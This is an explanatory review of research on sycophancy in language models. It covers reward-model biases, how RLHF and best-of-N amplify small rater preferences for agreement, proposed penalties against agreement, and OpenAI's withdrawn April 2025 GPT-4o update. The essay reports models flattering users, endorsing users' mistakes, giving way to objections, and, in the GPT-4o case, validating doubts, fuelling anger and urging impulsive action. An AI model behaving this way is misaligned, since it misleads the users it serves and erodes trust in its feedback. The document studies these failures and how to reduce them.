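People given no instructions behaved much like those told to be polite. In both groups, 16% said outright that they liked a special painting they had privately put among their least favourite. More often they avoided saying whether they liked it, or mentioned many things they liked and few that they didn't. Asking for honesty removed the gap in open dislike, though participants still admitted being less honest about the special paintings they disliked.

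The speakers' real preferences still showed. Judges watched recordings of the conversations and guessed, on a nine-point scale, how much each speaker liked each painting. For paintings special to the artist, they guessed 3.8 on average when the speaker disliked the painting and 6.0 when the speaker liked it. The speakers' private ratings had been 2.3 and 7.4. For the other paintings, the guesses were 3.7 and 5.9, almost as far apart. The artist's attachment to a painting therefore made speakers slightly readier to express approval, but it hardly affected how well listeners could tell whether the speaker liked a painting. However, someone who shows a chatbot one essay can't compare its reactions to different works, as a listener who hears about several paintings can.

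Communicating at a distance doesn't reliably make people more candid. In Dibble's experiment, students were as reluctant to share a failing grade by text or email as in person, although Dibble cites earlier work in which people delivered bad news more fully by email. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders returned more postcards carrying good news than bad in every city except Madrid, even though they didn't know the recipient. In all these cases, the person concerned would still have learned the bad news. People seem to criticise more freely when they believe the author won't hear the criticism or doesn't care.

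The language model assistants that Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested also gave warmer feedback when users claimed to have written the text. A test closer to the painting study would present the same essay as the user's own and as a stranger's, with and without a request for honesty. If models have learned human politeness, the request should remove most of the difference in warmth between feedback on the user's essay and feedback on the stranger's.

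### Enthusiasm for the unmotivated

A model's feedback also changes with what it is told about the author. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, comment on 600 eighth-grade essays. They kept each essay the same and added one sentence about the student.

If that sentence called the student unmotivated, the feedback became chummy and enthusiastic, with more use of "let's", "great" and "love". Students described as motivated got more direct comments on clarity, structure and grammar. The 20 words most typical of feedback for unmotivated students made up about 10% of the counted words when the prompt called the student unmotivated, compared with 5.8% when it gave no description. The researchers picked those words because they distinguished the two groups, so a rise was certain and only its size is informative. They also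 counted words rather than faults mentioned, so the result is better evidence about tone than about how much criticism students received.

The same essay earned more enthusiasm for one student than for another, which a general taste for positivity doesn't explain. Politeness might explain it, if criticism threatens a discouraged student more. Yet students described as low achievers, who presumably need encouragement too, got blunt corrections of their spelling and grammar, while high achievers got praise and suggestions that began with "consider". The high achievers' status could explain that pattern, but then motivated students should have been treated more gently too. If defenders of a theory can cite status in one case and fragility in the other, the theory is hard to refute unless someone measures beforehand how threatening each criticism would be.

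Tan and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Research on teachers has found that they overpraise minority students and withhold substantive criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist. The models likewise gave more praise and less constructive criticism to students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or learning-disabled. This supports the broader claim that models reproduce human habits of giving feedback, though this habit comes as much from stereotypes as from courtesy.

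### The case for softening, and the risk that nobody notices

Softened criticism isn't sycophancy if the user still learns what is wrong, and many teachers consider it good practice. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents Writor, a writing tool based on the methods of university writing centres. It pairs specific praise with criticism in the form of questions, examples or a reader's reactions. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers rated six qualities of its feedback and scored the balance of praise and criticism highest, at 3.84 out of 5. They argued that praise builds confidence and shows students which habits to keep. One tutor complained that ChatGPT, by contrast, always finds something to change, even in finished work.

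The same reviewers rated specificity lowest and gave the feedback only 3.00 for overall helpfulness. None of them took part as a student, and 22 of the 30 used sample texts instead of their own writing, so most had no reason to be embarrassed by criticism. Their ratings show that experienced teachers value balance, but they are weaker evidence that students learn more from it.

The main objection to softening criticism is that readers may miss it. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested this on 300 crowdworkers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. They rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's answer about each. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback and 46.7% of the time after explicit refutation. For German speakers, the figures were 28.6% and 43.8%. In both languages, only explicit refutation reliably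 moved beliefs towards the truth.

Even explicit refutation often failed, probably because it was easy to overlook. The models' answers to requests for search terms or papers averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained pushback, and participants were reading to pick out good search terms. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of wording, because explicit answers had to contain several refutations while indirect ones had pushback in at most two lines. Readers of the explicit answers therefore had more chances to notice an objection.

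The Chinese speakers, however, significantly corrected their beliefs only after reading answers that affirmed the statement first and then objected indirectly. Language may not be the reason, because they also had more formal education than the other groups and read about different statements. But the result suggests that training models to refute errors bluntly everywhere could help English and German speakers without helping everyone else.

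## The view that reward models add a lean of their own

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) scored the agreeability of answers in three sets of human comparisons and found that the answers raters preferred were only slightly more agreeable than the others. The more validating answer often won in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but often lost in the third dataset, Community Alignment. With PPO or best-of-N, though, the raters' choices affect the language model only through a reward model. If the reward model scores approval more highly than the raters did, the finished model can be more approving than any of them wanted.

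A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, then fit the whole model to the raters' choices. Its scores can differ from the raters' judgments for several reasons. The weights already hold associations from pretraining, and fitting only modifies them. The comparisons, often fewer than 100,000, cover a tiny part of what the reward model will later score. And any feature that predicts the raters' choices improves the fit, whether or not the raters cared about it.

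A reward model can learn a lean towards agreement from raters who have none. Suppose that users are right in 80% of the pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, and that raters always choose the accurate answer. Agreement then wins 80% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish correct users from mistaken ones fits these choices best with a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of agreement. It will apply that gap to mistaken users too, even though raters always preferred the correction in those cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also warns that validating true claims can teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. A reward model that could identify which claims were true would gain less from using agreement as a shortcut.

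### Every token as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested what ten open reward models favour. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code.

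The researchers measured sentiment using two lists of words that experts had already rated. The reward models gave higher scores to more positive words. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so those models separated "good" from "wonderful" more sharply than "bad" from "dreadful".

But the question asks for something good, so "love" is a better answer than "murder". When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the steeper slope moved to the negative side. Most of the sentiment result therefore shows that reward models take account of the question. Only five of the ten models showed the steeper negative slope, which might hint at some remaining tilt towards the positive. But there are only ten models, and they share developers and training data, so the difference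 between eight and five is too small to rely on.

Reward model scores can only be compared between answers to the same prompt, so lower scores on a negative question aren't evidence of a bias against negativity. In one small Gemma-based model, for example, the best score researchers found for a short reply was 9.4 when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and 4.6 when it asked for the worst.

In the same Gemma-based model, evasive replies such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well whether the question was about the best thing or the worst thing. Longer replies about how subjective the matter is did especially well for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate. That would matter for criticism, since a reviewer who calls everything a matter of taste would not identify any faults.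 The evidence so far comes from a few searches in one model.

The overvaluing of common words survives the objection better. This table gives the number of models, out of ten, in which more frequent words scored significantly higher:

| Question asks for | Before adjusting for sentiment | After adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

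Sentiment explains a good part of the effect for the two positive questions, but none of it for the question about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model's tendency to give common words a high probability has carried over into the scores.

A reward model's bonus for common words helps approval only indirectly, because common words are hardly more positive than rare ones. The bonus favours familiar phrasing more than praise, but it could still put criticism at a disadvantage if a compliment can use stock phrases while a precise objection needs unusual words. This can't be tested with single-token answers.

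Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people. On the website EloEverything, volunteers had chosen 1.8 million times which of two things, people or concepts they ranked higher. The rank correlation between a reward model and the volunteers averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. Volunteers put the universe first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average and put things like unconditional love, hope and happiness at the top. This is the study's best sign that reward models rank warmth higher than people do. However, the volunteers weren't the raters whose choices trained these models, and they saw pictures and answered a vaguer question.

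### Features that accompany good answers

A fairer comparison gives people and reward models the same pair of answers, identical except for one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both answers in a pair were rewrites, side effects of rewriting couldn't easily explain a preference. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same public collection of about 80,000 preferences.

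On average across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

Jargon shows how such a gap can arise. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5%. Raters probably disliked jargon in the training data too, but often saw it in answers that were better in other ways. The reward models' rate was close to the one in the training data and did not reflect that dislike.

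By contrast, these reward models added no lean of their own toward sycophancy, the feature closest to approval. The researchers wrote questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and paired two answers to each, one more agreeable to the user. The reward models conflicted with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs, close to the overall average. But people chose the agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often.

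Even the 40.6% is hard to interpret, because the people barely agreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1% for sycophancy, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The vote was therefore unanimous on about 22% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if three people voted by tossing coins. Such a majority is mostly noise, and no reward model could match it reliably. The vagueness result is much firmer, with an agreement rate of 85.7%, although the researchers themselves were the judges.

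To repair the reward models, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and added the feature to the rejected answer. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature taught the models to prefer the answer without it. On average, the rate at which the models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. The improvement was mostly in how the models judged vagueness (down 23 points) and jargon (down 17).

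For sycophancy, conflict rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this an overcorrection, since the models initially favored agreement less than people did. The 95% interval for the change runs from −11 to +19 points, so the repair may have had no effect. The method also seems poorly suited to agreement because, while needless jargon is nearly always a fault, agreement is right whenever the user is. Training pairs in which the agreeable answer always loses can't teach a model when to agree.

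The same experiment found a much stronger lean in language models asked directly which answer was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the sycophantic one roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Since language models often do the rating, their lean towards approval could enter training even if every reward model copied its raters perfectly. For example, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model, built as a weighted sum of scores for named qualities, to the choices of Google's Gemma. Sycophancy received a positive weight even though Gemma had been told to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages it. With this kind of reward model, a developer can see the weight and change its sign.

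### Penalties for doubt

In an early example, reward models turned a small human preference about how answers express uncertainty into a large one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities. The model's average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for answers that expressed doubt.

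The raters whose choices trained that reward model had a much weaker preference against hedging, choosing hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. If that means 45.5% against 54.5%, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.18. The reward model's gap was 5.89, which implies that the plain answer would win 99.7% of the time. Some of the difference comes from the test, because a hedge makes up a large part of a one-line answer but a tiny part of the long texts that raters usually compared. Raters might also have penalized hedging more if the answers had differed in no other way.

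More recent reward models also penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four much stronger recent ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

Fein and colleagues largely removed this bias by finding the direction in each model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones and subtracting it. Afterwards the models favoured direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. This is what one would expect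 if reward models use agreement as a sign of quality. Agreement is then harder to remove than a verbal habit like hedging, because it is bound up with the judgement of whether an answer is correct.

A penalty for doubt applies to hesitant praise as much as to hesitant criticism, so it isn't the same as a reward for approval. But if politeness theory is right, critics hedge more than admirers do. The penalty would lower the score of "You could perhaps trim the introduction" but not of "Your introduction is excellent." It wouldn't affect the blunt "Your introduction is too long" either, so this bias discourages gentle criticism in particular.

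### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Two of the ten reward models in the vocabulary study came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this further with 54 versions of the question and a psychological dictionary of words about agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Across the ten models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on preference data.

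The team then trained its own reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the underlying language model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took around 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method is designed to preserve features of the original language model.

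These experiments show that a reward model can keep a leaning that its raters didn't give it, but not that the leaning is towards approval. Naming love as the greatest thing in the world is different from praising someone's essay, and a reward model that favours words about relationships might still score an honest correction highly. The design also reveals only differences between model families, so comparing Llama with Gemma wouldn't detect a leaning towards approval that all pretrained models shared equally.

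If reward models did inherit such a lean, it would count twice, because the model in training usually has it too. The odds formula makes this easy to see in logarithms:

new log-odds of approval = starting log-odds + β × (gap from raters + inherited gap)

Suppose the starting model approves 80% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.39, and the reward model inherits a gap one-tenth that size. Even if raters have no preference, training with β = 5 adds 0.69 to the log-odds and raises approval to 89%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent this, because the reward itself pushes in the direction of the original lean.

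Developers also have a practical reason to build the reward model and the model it trains from the same family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that results dropped significantly when the two models came from different lineages.

### The same ratings on different pretrained models

Researchers could separate this view from the one about raters by fitting reward models to the same ratings, each starting from a different pretrained model. They would then measure the gap between the rewards each model gives to approving and critical answers. If the gap comes from the raters, it should be about the same in every reward model, but if it comes from pretraining, it should vary with the pretrained model and shrink as the number of ratings grows.

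Malik and colleagues used this design to test accuracy instead of approval. In some subjects, the pretrained model mattered far more than the preference data. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen outperformed those built on Llama models ten times as large. Knowledge clearly carries over from the pretrained model, and a reward model with more knowledge has less need for agreement as a stand-in for truth.

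Fein and colleagues' study comes closest to a test on approval. They gave reward models questions that each model could answer correctly unaided, then added a right or wrong answer suggested by the user. Three of the reward models came from the same Skywork training process, applied to different language models. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has the same Llama base as one of the three.

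The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last two come from the signal detection formulas used earlier for peer reviewers, with the approval threshold measured from the midpoint between right and wrong suggestions. A threshold of zero means no lean, and a negative threshold means a lean towards the user.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right | d′ | Approval threshold |
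|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| OpenAssistant | 63% | 60% | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Among the Skywork models, the underlying language model affected how well the reward model distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones, but barely changed the threshold. The smallest model favored mistaken users most often because it was the worst at telling them apart from correct ones. Switching to Ai2's training process while keeping the Llama base lowered the threshold by one standard deviation. Ai2's model distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones about as well as the best Skywork model, but favors more than twice as many mistaken users.

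On this evidence, the lean towards agreement depends more on the preference data and the training process than on pretraining, which supports the view that it comes from raters or something else in the data. But this is only one comparison, between two training processes that differ in more than their ratings. Each model also faced a different set of questions, because Fein and colleagues left out those it couldn't answer unaided. A lean towards the user also doesn't mean that a reward model prefers agreement on every prompt. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on only 30% to 40% of prompts with a false claim or a challenge from the user.

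Detecting a lean shared by every pretrained model would require a different test. Researchers could train reward models on equal numbers of pairs in which raters preferred approval and pairs in which they preferred criticism, with the answers matched for accuracy, length and tone. The raters' choices would then favor neither, so any gap between the scores for approval and criticism on new answers would have to come from the reward model itself.

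## How optimisation enlarges a small preference for agreement

A slight preference for agreement in raters' choices or in a reward model affects behaviour only through training. Training can't create this preference from nothing, because the formula would leave the starting model unchanged if every answer scored the same. But it can turn a slight advantage in score into a large difference in behaviour, whether the advantage comes from raters' tastes, their politeness or the reward model's own biases. Shapira and colleagues give the fullest account of how this happens, using cases where a user has stated or implied something false and the model can either agree or correct them.

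### A 55% preference

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of the pairs that set it against a correction. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is log(55/45), or 0.20. If the starting model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 30 to 70, or 0.43. With β = 5,

new odds of agreement = 0.43 × exp(5 × 0.20) = 1.17

which means that the trained model agrees 54% of the time. The last column below shows what happens if the same slight majority of raters favours correction instead.

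| β | Agreement, if 55% of choices favour agreement | Agreement, if 55% of choices favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

The raters are almost evenly divided in both columns, yet heavy training produces a model that either nearly always agrees or hardly ever does. The example assumes that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. Real scores vary, and that variation matters a good deal.

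Optimisation can enlarge other majority preferences in the same way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and training maximises reward with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model then gives the majority's answer every time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO, which include this penalty, still amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the starting model gives equally often, the odds formula with β = 10 turns odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to one.

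### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues' first theorem drops the assumption of equal scores. Call the factor exp(β × score) in the training formula an answer's weight. Then

change in agreement rate = covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

Agreement here is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, and both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers carry more weight on average than corrections do, and that is exactly when training increases agreement. With only two kinds of answer, the formula becomes

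change = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of corrections) / average weight

where p is the starting rate of agreement. In the example with β = 5, an agreeing answer has a weight of 2.73 and a correction a weight of 1, so the average is 1.52. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.73 / 1.52 = 0.24, which takes the model from 30% to 54%, as before.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the starting model's behaviour, which is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that enlargement effectively disappears if the starting model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user thinks, but this is true only under moderate optimisation pressure. With the same reward gap of 0.20, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time agrees 7% of the time at β = 10 and 36% at β = 20, because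 the weights grow exponentially with β and eventually outweigh the small starting variance.

When β is small, exp(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, and the formula simplifies further:

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Under light training, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score. This result, the second theorem, is why the average reward gap is worth measuring.

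A third theorem covers best-of-N, where an answer's weight is proportional to the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it, raised to the power N − 1. An answer at the 99th percentile has 1.3 times the weight of one at the 90th when N is 4, but 19 times the weight when N is 32. Both methods therefore give more weight to the highest-scoring answers as optimisation pressure rises.

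### When a few answers reverse the direction

Because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, the difference in average scores can wrongly predict whether agreement will increase. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple case. As a numerical example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the last, perhaps an unusually clear explanation, scores 5. Agreement then averages 1 and correction 0.05. A model that starts out evenly split agrees 60% of the time at β = 0.5, 52% at β = 1 and only 3% at β = 2, where the rare correction has a weight of about 22,000 and an agreeing answer a weight of about 7.

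Milder differences in spread can do the same. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the log-odds of agreement change by

β × reward gap + (β² / 2) × (variance of agreeing scores − variance of correcting scores)

The second term grows with the square of β, so it outweighs the first when β is large enough. With the same gap of 0.20 as in the 55% example, the scores of corrections might have a standard deviation of 0.3 and those of agreeing answers 0.2. At β = 10, agreement would then fall from 30% to 21% instead of rising to 76%.

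The reversal can also favour agreement, if a few very persuasive endorsements of a mistake outscore everything else. The exact formula assumes that training takes full account of every possible answer. This is least realistic where a few rare answers decide the outcome, because training has to sample those answers first. A batch of eight would include the exceptional correction above only 4% of the time.

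### From raters' choices to the gap

The raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement give the exact size of the reward gap, as well as its sign, if the reward model fits their choices perfectly. Shapira and colleagues also prove a version for reward models that fit less well:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − error / (δ × (1 − δ))

The error is the average difference between the raters' true probabilities and the reward model's, on pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction. All these probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a 55% preference and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a positive gap only if the error is below 1.8 percentage points. Few reward models can be that accurate, so the guarantee is useful for strong biases but of little use for slight ones.

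If a reward model doesn't closely fit the raters' preferences, its gap can even have the opposite sign to theirs. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers in which raters prefer the second to the fourth, the fourth to the third, and the third to the second, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. The raters' log-odds average 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting scores give a gap of 0.07 in favour of correction. A reward model's gap is therefore not a safe guide to what raters wanted, particularly when the gap is small.

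### Which answers real reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions from a test set that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had built. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure, and in others the user doubts the model's first answer without giving a reason. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to put accuracy first. The reward models then scored all 128.

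Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on the remaining 60% to 70%, so harder optimisation should make a model *more* willing to correct the user on most of the prompts.

The share with a positive gap may also be somewhat inflated. Shapira and colleagues point out that the two sets of instructions could have changed the style of the answers as well as their stance, so a reward model might score some answers higher more because of their encouraging manner than because they agree. Some of their prompts also have the user suggest the *correct* answer, where agreement ought to score higher. If those prompts counted towards the total, the share for prompts where the user is mistaken would be lower.

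Next they tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N to a model that had been through SFT but not preference training. A larger N increased sycophancy on prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on prompts with a negative gap.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, and a reward model that scores agreement higher will naturally select more of it. The result does show that a gap measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers a different model wrote without such instructions. It also suggests that reversals driven by a few extreme scores were too rare to change the overall direction.

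A version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT version across the full set of prompts. The variance factor could explain this even if corrections usually score higher. Suppose that agreement scores 0.20 higher than correction on 35% of prompts, where the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and that correction scores 0.20 higher on the other 65%, where the model agrees only 5% of the time. At β = 5, agreement rises by 24 points on the first group and falls by 3 on the second, for an overall rise of about 6 points. Agreement can therefore increase overall even when it scores higher on only a minority of prompts, if the model starts out undecided on those and rarely agrees on the rest. Alternatively, the rewards used in the PPO training may have favoured agreement more than the three reward models in the study did.

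Sharma, Tong and colleagues told a model to endorse users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each prompt and used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best. The chosen answers were less sycophantic than the unselected ones. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the chosen answers still endorsed the mistake, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always favoured the truth chose from the same answers.

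### How much enlargement happens in training

*From Preference Data to Personalization* follows the process step by step. Researchers at Meta trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. A language model judge scored the answers using a written rubric. The team picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one rewarding it and one rewarding its opposite. The team's request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections when the user is wrong.

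The researchers then measured how often each model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. After 10 training steps, models trained on the two kinds of rubric differed by 0.34 percentage points on average. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the failure rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The theory predicts this steady growth, and all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction from step 250 on. But the effect was small, even though the team had selected the values to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

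*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the SFT version of OLMo 3 abandoned about 12% of its correct answers when a user objected. DPO raised this to 35% when the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a small Qwen model. A DPO run with the labels swapped lowered it to 0.6%. Relative to the SFT version, the first run multiplied the odds of giving way by about 4, and the second divided them by more than 20.

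The large Qwen model gives way 22.5 times as often as the small one, although the pairs contain no explicit examples of this. The swapped run is good evidence that the same data can reduce agreement as well as increase it, though it isn't a clean case of rewarding criticism because it also taught the model to write like a much weaker one.

Preference data that favours agreement doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found that preferred answers activated the internal direction for agreement more strongly than rejected ones in all three of their models, yet preference training increased sycophancy in fewer than half of their comparisons. They also found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most after preference training, by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem also applies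 to that stage, because it makes no assumption about where scores come from, but their account of rater bias can't explain the rise.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. They look for the model closest to the one that ordinary training would produce, among all those that agree with mistaken users no more often than the starting model did. One can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer to a mistaken user:

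penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

If this is negative, the penalty is zero. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.20, the whole reward gap, and agreement stays at 30% however large β is. Within each group, the model still learns to prefer clearer or better-organised answers. But the penalty only stops agreement from growing, so any sycophancy in the starting model remains. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average steady across prompts.

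The weak point of penalising agreement is that it has to be detected automatically and reliably. A model can endorse a claim by leaving out the obvious objection, which is hard to tell from neutrality. Suppose the starting model agrees openly in 24% of answers and tacitly in 6%, and the detector catches only open agreement. With β = 10 and a penalty of 0.20, open agreement falls to 17% but tacit agreement grows to 32%, so the model agrees about half the time. That is better than the 76% without the penalty, but much of the agreement is now tacit and the detector misses it.

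The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs a way to detect that. This may be the harder requirement. A reward model that could detect users' mistakes could simply score corrections higher. Fein and colleagues tried to remove only agreement with users who were wrong and failed, which suggests that it is difficult to separate from agreement with users who are right.

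Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer is. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward and used the result to choose among up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. As the number of comments to choose from grew, those chosen by the original reward depended more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, while those chosen by the penalised reward depended less on it.

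That is encouraging, but the test concerned people's opinions of poems, so the system didn't have to recognise factual mistakes, which is the hardest part. Choosing among 32 answers is also fairly weak optimisation. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle, and a model trained against one for thousands of steps would have far more opportunity to exploit its errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

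OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which a developer blamed sycophancy partly on a change in rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

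OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

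The odds formula shows how a new mixture of rewards could have this effect even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 0.5 higher. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the combined reward favours correction by 0.14, and a model that starts at 30% agreement falls to 10% at β = 10. If they have half the weight, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.10, and the same model rises to 54%.

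OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they measured users' approval, which the training had just rewarded. Choosing the version that users liked therefore selected for approval again.

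*Lecture 9*, by Lambert, treats the GPT-4o episode as over-optimisation, in which training on an imperfect measure continues until it harms the real goal. The lecture describes a well-known experiment in which a large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the data for smaller ones. As training against a small reward model continued, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores peaked and then fell. Lambert suspects that the users' ratings overpowered the other GPT-4o rewards because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to move. OpenAI is more cautious and calls its own explanation an early assessment.

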